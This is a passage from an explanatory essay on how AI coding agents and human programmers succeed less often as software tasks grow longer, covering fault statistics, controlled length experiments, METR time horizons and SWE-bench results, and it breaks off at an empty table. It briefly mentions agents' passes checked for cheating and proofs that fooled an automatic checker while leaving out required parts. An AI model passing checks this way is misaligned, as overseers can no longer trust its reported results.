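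These numbers are poor evidence of how human success rates change with project size. They are grouped by company size, and a large company can run small projects. Standish surveyed executives and has not published the underlying data, so outsiders cannot check how it chose the projects or whether the executives mostly recalled their worst ones.

The definition of success is also a problem. A team that delivers an excellent program in nine months has failed by this measure if it promised six, but would have succeeded if it had asked for a year. The figures therefore depend as much on the estimates as on the software. *KEY LESSONS FROM STANDISH'S 2015 CHAOS REPORT* (2015) reports that the firm replaced planned scope with customer outcomes as a criterion for success, because many projects had met every target and still left the customer unsatisfied. Success rates from before and after that change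 are not comparable.

Large projects probably do fail more often than small ones, though the *Chaos* figures cannot show how much more often. A longer project gives requirements more time to change, and more people have to agree on what they are building.

### Complexity that no tool removes

In the 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of a large operating system at IBM, gave a general reason why large programs are hard to write. Brooks separated essential complexity, which belongs to the problem, from accidental complexity, which comes from programmers' tools and methods. The tax rules in a payroll program are essential complexity, because the program has to apply every band and exemption correctly whatever language it is written in. Keeping track by hand of where each number sits in the computer's memory is accidental complexity, and modern languages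 have largely removed it.

The essay argued that no single advance in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within ten years. The argument is partly arithmetic. If accidental work takes up half of a programmer's time, removing all of it can only double the programmer's output. A tenfold gain would require accidental work to be at least nine-tenths of the work, and Brooks thought that earlier advances had already reduced it below that share.

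Brooks also observed that a program grows by adding different elements rather than repeating the same ones. These elements interact, so complexity increases faster than size. The 200 file converters described earlier are an exception.

People and models both face the essential part when they program. A coding agent that never misplaces a bracket still has to apply the tax rules correctly, and a larger payroll system has more rules to apply. This is a reason to expect success to fall as tasks grow, but it does not set a minimum error rate. Brooks was writing about better tools for people who would still do the essential thinking themselves. A model that does some of that thinking could improve at the essential part as well as the accidental one.

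### How large systems get built anyway

Telephone exchanges work nearly all the time, even though the programs that run them contain many faults. Part of the reason is that developers build these programs in stages. Ericsson developed its exchange software, which has over a thousand modules, through a long sequence of releases over more than 30 years. In each of the five releases that Galinac Grbac and colleagues examined, between 71 and 302 new or changed modules had reported faults. Each release was a much smaller job than the whole product and began from code that customers were already using. Other research they cite found that reused modules had fewer faults per line than new ones, and that faults per line gradually fell as a system matured.

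In studies collected by Panko, a single reviewer reading through a module found only 20% to 40% of its errors, which is why companies inspect code in teams. If three reviewers each find 30% of the errors independently, together they find 66%, and five find 83%. Panko reports that team inspections find about 80% in practice. Reviewers are much worse at noticing something missing than something wrong, just as the agents' audits never caught the option missing from their version of grep.

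Testing then takes up about a third of all development effort, according to the same account. At Ericsson, local development centres tested their modules in simulated environments, a separate centre tested the assembled system, and another organisation tried it in a real network before it went into service. In all five releases, tests of the assembled system found more faults per line than the local tests, perhaps because some faults appear only when the parts run together. Fenton and Ohlsson found the opposite in the two releases they studied, so which stage finds more faults probably depends on how each company divides the work.

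These stages remove most of the faults they can detect. In Fenton and Ohlsson's data, testers found about six faults per thousand lines before release. Site tests and the first year of operation then revealed another 0.3 to 0.6. *What you can and cannot do with the basic metrics* cites earlier research finding that a small proportion of hidden faults causes most failures in use. Engineers can therefore keep a system reliable for years by repairing the faults that users meet.

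In terms of the earlier formula *e*(1 − *d*), people who build large systems make mistakes at a fairly high rate, *e*, and put a lot of effort into raising *d*, the share they catch.

### The vulnerabilities of 2026

Published fault densities count only the faults that people have found. In 2026 people began using AI to search released software much more thoroughly, and they found many more. Security faults are usually counted by their entries in a public catalogue, the CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck, a security firm, had counted 100,222 new entries for the year by 13 November. Another tracker's count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. The monthly figures in Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) rise from 4,275 in January to 17,004 in October.

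A researcher at VulnCheck credits AI-assisted search with finding most of the faults the firm is seeing. Software makers had generally released the affected programs before these faults were published, so the faults had survived whatever review and testing the makers did. This suggests that older estimates of the faults remaining in human-written code were too low, at least for faults that matter to security.

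The surge still does not give a human fault rate, because nobody knows how many lines of code people and their models searched. The monthly counts are also based on the date of publication, which may come years after the mistake. The list does not separate human-written code from model-written code, and some of the affected software is recent enough to contain both.

Changes in reporting also affect the counts. Epoch AI gives the example of Linux, whose developers gained the power to issue their own entries in February 2024 and then issued thousands for routine bug fixes. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) summarises a mid-year forecast that attributes the rise to changes in reporting as well as to AI-assisted discovery. How much AI contributed is uncertain. VulnCheck (2026) attributed only 1,061 vulnerabilities to AI-assisted discovery in the first half of the year, about 3% of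 the entries that Epoch AI recorded for those months. That is far below a majority, although the steepest growth came later and finders may not always disclose how they found a fault.

Attackers have so far exploited few of these faults. Cornelißen, citing VulnCheck, puts the share at a steady 1.4% or so. A program can evidently contain a serious fault for years without harming anyone, which is one reason customers considered so much of this software reliable.

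### Comparing people with models

The records support the claim that people also succeed less often as the work gets larger. They are much less useful for deciding whether success falls faster for models, because the human figures mostly describe organisations. Up to eleven development centres worked on a single release of the Ericsson software, separate groups tested it, and faults could come to light in hundreds of exchanges. A coding agent that writes a program in one run has none of that help, so comparing its first finished version with a mature product favours the people.

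The comparison can also be unfair to the human participants. Panko's were mostly students who worked alone on small problems, often without systematic testing. An agent that can run and correct its program has an advantage over them that has little to do with how often it makes mistakes.

The surviving records are also selective. Fault densities come from systems that reached customers, and cancelled projects usually leave no such data, whereas benchmarks normally count every attempt an agent makes, including the hopeless ones. METR's timed tasks allow a closer comparison because people, some of whom failed, attempted the same tasks as the models. But those people worked alone, and large programs are seldom written by one person.

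## Controlled experiments that vary only the length of the task

A 10,000-line program usually requires more decisions than a 100-line one, and harder ones. If a model succeeds less often on the longer program, either the extra length or the extra difficulty could be the cause. Researchers have tried to separate the two by choosing one easy kind of step and varying how many of those steps a model must complete.

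Dziri and colleagues ran early experiments of this kind alongside the proofs in *Faith and Fate*. Accuracy on multiplication and other multi-step problems fell as the number of steps grew. They took this as evidence that language models struggle to combine simple operations. Later experiments have controlled the steps more closely and used models that write out their reasoning before answering.

### Keeping a running total

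In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave each model a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99, and asked it to keep a running total of the numbers for the words it received. If "apple" is 12 and "chair" is −40, a model that receives "apple" on the first turn should answer 12, and if it receives "chair" next, it should answer −28. The list supplies all the knowledge the model needs and the words it receives supply the plan, so the model only has to carry out the plan.

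The first experiments used seven models that had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Five of them were almost always right on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. By the compounding formula, its average error rate was at least 4.5% per turn, so the rate must have risen during the task. Sinha and colleagues confirmed this by checking whether each answer was right given the previous one, so that an old mistake did not count against later turns.

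The models could look up a word's number, or add two numbers, almost perfectly over long runs. Their accuracy fell slowly when they had to keep a running total of numbers given to them directly, and fell further when they also had to look the numbers up. They mostly had difficulty keeping track of a changing value while doing something else.

Larger models lasted for more turns, even where smaller ones were nearly perfect on the first. Reasoning before answering made a much bigger difference. In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues supplied many words at once and measured how many a model could add up with 80% accuracy. Answering directly, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2 could manage more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If the error rate per word was constant, it was about 0.19% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.01% for GPT-5,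 a difference that a test with a single addition would hardly have shown.

Sinha and colleagues contrast the models' rising error rate with the performance of people, who usually get better at a task with practice. However, they did not give people the same task, so the experiment is no evidence that success falls faster for models than for people.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

A model's error rate might rise because the conversation gets longer or because the model's own mistakes accumulate in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones whose error rate they controlled, then measured the model's accuracy on turn 100.

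Both explanations were partly right. When all the earlier answers were correct, models were still less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, although models with more than 200 billion parameters almost avoided this decline. Accuracy fell further when the earlier answers contained errors, and it fell more as the number of errors rose. Larger models were no less prone to this second effect, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that a model trained to produce a likely continuation of a text will tend to continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake. The experimenters inserted the errors themselves, so the result is good evidence that earlier errors cause later ones.

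Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not become less accurate after earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewarded correct answers, or because they worked out each answer without referring to earlier ones. A coding agent can rarely ignore its earlier work, because it has to extend the program it has already written.

Other studies suggest that reasoning does not always solve the problem. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) showed failed attempts at problems from eight reasoning tasks to 11 models. Accuracy dropped by 10–20%, and the new attempts tended to contain errors similar in structure to the old ones. Neither external feedback nor the models' own successful checking removed the effect. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that reasoning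 models, though much more accurate overall, were also more likely to be wrong when more of their earlier output was wrong. This evidence is weaker because a hard problem can cause both early and late mistakes. Earlier errors affected models less on its coding task, one of two exceptions to the general pattern.

An earlier mistake can also be useful if the agent corrects it. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors within the same run. Agents recovered from 76% of the later errors when both errors were of the same type, and from 47.5% when the types differed. Agents may have reused a correction that had worked before, though some types of error may be easier to correct. Recovering from only some errors brought little benefit. Agents completed 60% of the runs in which they recovered from every error, 18% of those in which they recovered from some, and 21% of those in which they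 recovered from none.

Removing old mistakes from the context is another possible remedy. Sinha and colleagues found that models without reasoning stayed accurate for longer when they could see only the most recent turns. This works for a running total because the model needs only the latest total from its earlier work, but a coding agent may still need decisions it made much earlier.

### *The Illusion of Thinking*

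Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Models had to list every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

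Reasoning models solved the small versions but began to fail at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18% of the eight-disk puzzles and almost none with nine. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the models also wrote less reasoning, although their length limits allowed much more. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not learned general methods for solving problems, and suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

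Accuracy seems to collapse suddenly partly because the length of the task is counted in disks instead of moves. A model with a constant 0.5% chance of error on each move would solve 73% of six-disk puzzles, 28% of eight-disk puzzles and 0.6% of ten-disk puzzles.

A larger study has the same problem. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle. Accuracy often fell by more than 50% once a puzzle passed a certain size. They argue that genuine reasoning would decline gradually and that an abrupt fall indicates reliance on superficial patterns. But in puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, where each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, the ordinary compounding of errors would also produce an abrupt fall.

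A constant error rate per move does not explain every result. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with twelve. If every move carried the same risk, the first error would come at about the same point in both. Adding disks therefore seems to change the difficulty of the moves as well as their number.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, varied only the length of the Tower of Hanoi task by always using ten disks and asking for the first *c* moves. They also gave the models a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed as *c* grew, so the models were failing to carry out a method they had been given.

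Raju and Netrapalli found that a constant, independent error rate fitted their results poorly. They propose that small errors build up in the model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token affects the next, and that the answer goes wrong when the total error crosses a threshold. In the simplest version of their formula, the chance of a correct answer of length *c* is 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)), where *r* measures the noise. The table compares this with a constant error rate for two imaginary models that both succeed half the time at 100 moves.

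| Moves | Constant error rate | Errors that build up to a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 84% | Almost 100% |
| 50 | 71% | 94% |
| 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 200 | 25% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.7% |

Under the second formula, good results on short tasks are a poor guide to results on longer ones. Someone who saw 94% success at 50 moves and assumed a constant error rate would expect 77% at 200 moves, but the true figure is 16%.

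The formula fitted most of the results for three models on eight tasks, including two problems from *Faith and Fate*. The fit does not prove that attention is the cause, because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each model and task, and a version with a different assumption about how errors accumulate fitted about as well. The experiments do show that the error rate depends on how the problem is presented. When prompted to label each digit with its place value, Gemini 2.5 Flash multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt.

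### Which objections hold up

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the Tower of Hanoi results reflected limits on the length of a model's answer. Listing every move for a tall stack takes a lot of text, and models sometimes stop early to avoid a very long answer. But by Lawsen's own estimate, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for about 12 disks, and most models failed before reaching nine.

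Stopping early cannot explain illegal moves either. With eight disks, Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move typically came after about 40 or 50 of the 255 moves needed. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested whether output limits caused the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. The model still struggled at around eight disks, so output limits are at most a small part of the explanation.

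Lawsen's second objection was that some of the River Crossing puzzles in the original experiments have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people cannot be solved. The objection is correct, and Shojaee and colleagues now consider only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They reply that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

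When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues restricted the River Crossing test to solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably moved 100 pairs across the river in a boat that holds four, which took up to 200 moves. It did worst with five pairs and a boat that holds three, where very few sequences of moves work. River Crossing is therefore a poor test of how task length affects errors, because the size of the boat matters much more than the number of moves.

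Lawsen also asked models to write a program that prints the solution to the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though Lawsen ran too few trials to measure the success rate precisely. Shojaee and colleagues answer that the algorithm is well known and probably appears in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models could follow the steps themselves. Both points are reasonable, but the program is the better test for anyone who needs working software, since a programmer would never write out 32,767 moves by hand. Writing a program turns the long task into a short one, though, which is possible only when the steps follow a pattern.

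### Several problems in the same code

Fang, He and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to programming in *CodeWalk*. They took real bugs from open-source projects and found earlier versions of the code that contained two or three of them at once. Each bug shared a file with at least one of the others. A coding agent received the failing tests and had to make all of them pass. In a second task, models had to complete proofs that chains of functions were correct, where each function used the result of the one before.

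The last column of the table shows how often a model would solve all three problems together if it solved each as often as when given that problem alone and the results were independent.

| Task and model | One problem | Two | Three | Three, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bugs, GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 86.5% | 78.6% | 100% |
| Bugs, Kimi-K3 | 82% | 61.5% | 43.5% | 55% |
| Bugs, Qwen3.5-9B | 43.5% | 17.5% | 6.5% | 8% |
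| Proofs, GPT-5.6-Sol | 94% | 69% | 35% | 83% |
| Proofs, Kimi-K3 | 87.9% | 69.6% | 57.9% | 68% |

The two stronger models did worse than independence predicts on both tasks. No model completed any of the proofs with ten functions. The automatic checker accepted 19 from GPT-5.6-Sol, but all of them left out required parts.

Fang and colleagues attribute much of the decline in bug repair to interference between the bugs. They count a failure as interference if the model could fix every bug separately but not together, which was true of 39% of Kimi-K3's failures and 100% of GPT-5.6-Sol's. The second figure was inevitable, because GPT-5.6-Sol had fixed every bug when given it separately. The category can also include failures to find a bug, since the agent had no description of the bugs and did not know how many there were. The experiment shows that combining the bugs made them harder to fix,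 but not how much of the extra difficulty came from conflicting repairs.

In a third task, models judged, without running any code, whether two Java programs always behaved the same way. When Fang and colleagues joined ten pairs of methods into one long pair of programs, GPT-5.6-Sol's accuracy fell from 99% to 72%. It and Kimi-K3 still detected nearly all real differences but recognised only about half of the equivalent pairs. A model that reviews long programs might therefore raise many false alarms.

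After Fang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on its own successful attempts at combined problems, its success rate rose from 18% to 52% on new tasks with two bugs, but only from 7% to 13% on new tasks with three.

### From puzzles to software projects

Newer models also do worse as tasks get longer. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) has models write code that takes a simulated 3D world through a series of stages. On one of its tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score with 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short sequences. Its score fell much less when it worked through OpenAI's Codex harness. The benchmark groups tasks by number of stages, so the longer ones may also be harder in other ways. However, the difference between harnesses suggests that the rate of decline depends partly on the harness.

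There are some signs of self-conditioning in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures on each benchmark resembled self-conditioning, for instance because the agent kept repeating an unsuccessful search. This estimate relies on their judgment, and nobody altered the agents' histories to test whether they would have succeeded with different ones.

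The controlled experiments show ways that added length can cause failure, but they cannot predict how often an agent will finish a real project. In the running-total task, one wrong answer ends a perfect run, whereas a coding agent can run its tests and fix the error. A project also requires many kinds of decisions, and a model that gets 0.01% of additions wrong may err far more often when choosing how a program should store its data.

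## Tasks timed against human programmers: the shape of the success curve

The controlled experiments repeated a few simple operations many times. METR, whose data Zhao analysed, instead uses varied software tasks and measures the length of each by the time skilled people need for it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single decisions that take a person 1 to 30 seconds, such as picking out the file most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from one minute to about 30 hours, and seven are machine-learning research problems of about eight hours each. For example, one nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and a 56-minute task is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, with only examples to work from. METR's current set has 228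 tasks, in about 80 families of similar tasks.

### How METR times people and grades agents

METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt its tasks. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. If one person succeeds in an hour and another in four hours, the task counts as two hours long, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. Where METR has no reliable time, it uses an expert's estimate.

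METR then runs each agent on every task, usually six to eight times. A program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail, and reviewers check suspicious passes for cheating. A task counts as long only if people could not easily divide the work between them, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks. Debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each fix may reveal a new problem.

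METR fits a success curve to each agent's results, using the logistic formula *p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and *p* is the agent's chance of success. The parameter *h* is called the 50% time horizon because when *t* = *h*, the logarithms cancel and *p* = σ(0) = 1/2. The slope β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

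With natural logarithms, the formula becomes *p* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), so for a given β, the success rate depends only on the ratio of *t* to *h*. If β is 1, the agent completes one-third of tasks twice as long as its horizon and two-thirds of tasks half as long. If β is 2, those shares are one-fifth and four-fifths.

The 80% horizon follows from the same formula. σ(*x*) equals 0.8 when e^(−*x*) is 1/4, or *x* = log 4, so setting β(log *h* − log *t*) to log 4 gives *t* = *h*(1/4)^(1/β). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, Ord cites a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. A quarter of 59 is almost 15, so β was very close to 1. For the models as a group, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, so β was about 0.86. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average β of roughly 0.6, which is almost the same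 slope if METR was using base-2 logarithms.

A model may reliably complete some tasks at its 50% horizon and reliably fail others. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a similar pattern across 26 models. In their data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts were all passes or all failures, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the chance of success depended only on a task's length. Tasks of the same length evidently differ considerably in difficulty, so success falls with length partly because fewer of the long tasks are within the agent's ability at all, and not only because it has more chances to make a mistake.

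### Which curve fits

Ord fitted a constant hazard rate to the results of six agents from the original study. The resulting curve matched some agents better than METR's curve and others worse, and Ord judged the two about equally good overall. Ord did not test the two curves formally, but preferred the constant hazard rate because it was simpler, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under a constant hazard rate, the 80% horizon is 32% as long as the 50% horizon, which is reasonably close to the 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

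Later results are further from that prediction. In a note of March 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 11 hours and 59 minutes. Its figures imply an 80% horizon of about an hour and ten minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon rather than the predicted third. In Weibull curves fitted to METR's data, the best-fitting κ is below 1 for every model up to Claude Opus 4.5, and usually between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. The measured hazard therefore falls as tasks lengthen, although Zhao showed that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the same result.

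The choice of curve matters little for tasks near the 50% horizon but a great deal for much shorter or longer tasks. The table shows the success rates of an imaginary agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Curve | Six-minute tasks | One-hour tasks | 100-hour tasks | Longest task at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 99.3% | 93% | 0.1% | 9 minutes |
| Weibull, κ = 0.7 | 97% | 87% | 3% | 85 seconds |
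| Logistic, β = 1 | 99.0% | 91% | 9% | 6 minutes |
| Logistic, β = 0.6 | 94% | 80% | 20% | 17 seconds |

For tasks far beyond the horizon, doubling the length squares the chance of success if the hazard is constant, but only about halves it on the logistic curve with β = 1. On the shallowest curve, the agent has a one-in-five chance of completing a 100-hour project and fails about one in 17 six-minute jobs.

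METR's March note compared the original logistic curve with about ten alternatives. For each one, METR left out a family of tasks, fitted the curve to the rest, and used it to predict the missing results. A logistic curve with the same slope, β, for every model predicted them best. The Weibull curve predicted them about as well as the logistic curve with a separate β for each model. Using a shared slope lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to about 8 hours and 20 minutes, and raises its 80% horizon to a little over an hour and a half.

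If all models share a slope, a better model moves the whole curve towards longer tasks without changing its shape. All of its horizons grow by the same factor, and success still falls from 80% to 50% when tasks become about five times as long. METR's test does not prove that the slopes are identical. With so few tasks, the estimate of each model's slope is noisy, so an average slope can predict better even when the true slopes differ somewhat. But the test gives no reason to think that success falls more gently for newer models than for older ones when task length grows by a given factor.

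Nguyen and Fithian also found that a shared slope predicted better on all but one of 12 measures. Predictions improved again when they dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for the models hardly rose between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily among shorter tasks and among longer ones. Extending a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. For the strongest models, this more flexible curve is nearly the same as the ordinary logistic one. The tasks end at 30 hours, and whether difficulty keeps rising at the same rate beyond that is unknown.

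### Failures on very easy tasks

Capable agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person a few seconds or minutes, and these failures have a surprisingly large effect on the estimated horizons. For each result, the fitting procedure adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the curve gave that result. The penalty for a failure is 0.7 if the predicted success rate was 50%, but 6.9, or ten times as much, if it was 99.9%. The procedure can reduce that larger penalty by making the whole curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

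METR measured the effect by changing Opus 4.6's record so that every attempt at a task under 15 minutes counted as a success. The altered record was strictly better than the real one, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. In an earlier reply to critics, METR (2026) acknowledged that improving on very long tasks can similarly lower a model's 80% horizon, because the whole curve is fitted with only two numbers.

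One remedy is to cap the predicted success rate just below 100%. METR tried a cap of 99.5%, based on research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time. A cap is plausible for software work because an agent can misread even a simple instruction.

These curves are of little use for estimating a 99% horizon. METR thinks measuring one would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them broken. If 2% of the tasks were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its estimated 99% horizon would be zero.

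### How the human programmers fared

In the group of tasks that take from a minute to 30 hours, METR's programmers made 558 timed attempts, and 286 (51%) succeeded.

On the human success curve that Ord examined, people completed about half of the tasks that were an hour and a half long. With a constant hazard, they would have completed only 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. A Weibull curve through the two observed points has a κ below about 0.4. METR's Weibull fit for Opus 4.6 implies a κ of about 0.5, so the human curve is flatter than the model's, but the difference is smaller than for most earlier models.

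Several flaws in the data could produce a difference of that size. The human curve combines people of different ability, as Ord noted, and METR may have had stronger people attempt the harder tasks, which would raise the human success rate on long tasks. Other flaws work in the opposite direction. METR reports that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that people had little incentive to finish the longest tasks, which is why METR has played down the human success rates.

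The same post, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, proposes comparing a model with people directly by finding the task length at which their success curves cross. For Claude Opus 4.5, the result was the absurd figure in the title, which is about 845,000 years. If people with better incentives would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the crossing point drops to 35.9 minutes. The estimate is unstable because the two curves have nearly the same slope, so a small change to either moves the crossing point a long way. METR's data therefore gives little support to the claim that success falls faster for models than for people as tasks get longer, but doesn't rule it out.

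METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates how long a task takes, which affects the models' horizons. If two people finish a task in one hour and four hours, and two others give up after six, METR counts it as a two-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis from November 2026, took the failures into account and found that the models' horizons rose by 28–47%. METR accepts that including the failures would lengthen the tasks, but left them out because so many had irrelevant causes. The correction mostly changes the scale, since the agents complete the same tasks as before and only the human times for those tasks grow.

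### Few long tasks and uncertain times

The estimates for the strongest models depend on a small number of tasks. According to *how to game the metr plot*, METR had only 14 tasks in the range of one to four hours in 2025, when the leading models had horizons in that range. The task topics were public, so a company could train its models on similar work, even by accident. METR's *February 2026 progress report* acknowledges that most of the original tasks took eight hours or less. METR has since enlarged the set, but it still warned in 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon as 5.3 to 66 hours.

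METR removed the public tasks to see how much they affected the results. Most models' horizons changed by less than 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. A handful of research problems caused nearly all of that drop, including one that Opus 4.5 had never solved and Opus 4.6 solved every time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the results are genuine. Even so, a few tasks of a kind that a model is good at can add hours to its horizon.

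The human times are also rough. For 29% of the tasks, they are experts' estimates rather than measurements, and Cotra notes that estimates are more common for the longest tasks. METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of the experts' estimates within a factor of four. Nathan Witkin criticised the whole approach in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. He later argued in the same publication that similar results from other benchmarks offer little reassurance, because many of them also rely on estimated times.

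Noise in the recorded task times makes success appear to decline more gradually with task length than it does. Some tasks recorded as eight hours really take three, so an agent that completes them appears to do well on eight-hour work. Some tasks recorded as one hour also take three, and failures on them make the agent look less reliable on short work. METR tried to correct for this by adding more noise, measuring the effect, and extrapolating back to zero noise. The correction cut Opus 4.6's 50% horizon to about 7 hours 38 minutes and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. After the same correction, the Weibull curve, the shared-slope curve and the curve with a ceiling all gave 50% horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. METR considers the size of the correction very uncertain and cannot rule out a 60% reduction or no reduction.

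Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR overstates 80% horizons about tenfold because it ignores how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. That estimate seems too large. Nguyen and Fithian allowed for this variation and still got curves close to METR's for the strongest models. Most of METR's own alternative analyses raise the 80% horizon.

### Tidy tasks and untidy work

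METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and an automatic test for success. Much of a programmer's paid work is less tidy, as METR agrees. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as novelty, limited resources and a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. METR also reports that agents do substantially worse when their work is graded as a whole instead of scored automatically. Some newer tasks call for judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

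Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style estimates with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use models. At 80% success, the estimated time horizons were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Naam derived the estimates from a general index of benchmark scores, not from METR's own tests, so part of the gap may come from the conversion. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that time horizons measured on tidy tasks don't reliably predict those on untidy tasks.

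The time a task takes humans predicts model success better on some sets of tasks than on others. METR mentions that on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should roughly reflect the hours involved, and METR has no explanation for the result.

Familiarity with the code also makes a large difference to the human times. When Kwa and colleagues compared times for some repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. METR's times mostly come from people who are new to the code, and the agents' results on these repairs were consistent with their horizons in contractors' time. Measured in maintainers' time, an agent's nine-hour horizon might be only 30 minutes to two hours.

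## Benchmarks of small tasks and of changes to existing code

In most coding benchmarks, an agent has to change an existing program. Agents now pass nearly all of the smallest tasks, such as fixing a single bug. They score much lower on benchmarks that require larger changes, but those benchmarks often also have vaguer instructions or stricter grading, so size may explain only part of the difference.

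### Isolated bug fixes

Early benchmarks such as HumanEval asked a model to write one short function from a description. By 2024 leading models could do most of these tasks, and researchers moved on to repairs in real projects. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released that year, has 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, an AI agent receives a report of a problem and the code from before a person fixed it. Hidden tests then check that the problem is gone and that the rest of the program still works. The human fixes average only 38 lines added or deleted, according to *Lolbench* (Peng, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

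Claude Opus 5 ranked first on Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) on 1 September 2026, with a score of 97%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because so many get near the maximum score. It tested nearly all the listed models in the same simple harness, which gives the model only a command line, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to complete them.

| Model | Under 15 minutes (194 tasks) | 15 minutes to 1 hour (261 tasks) | 1 to 4 hours (42 tasks) |
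|---|---|---|---|
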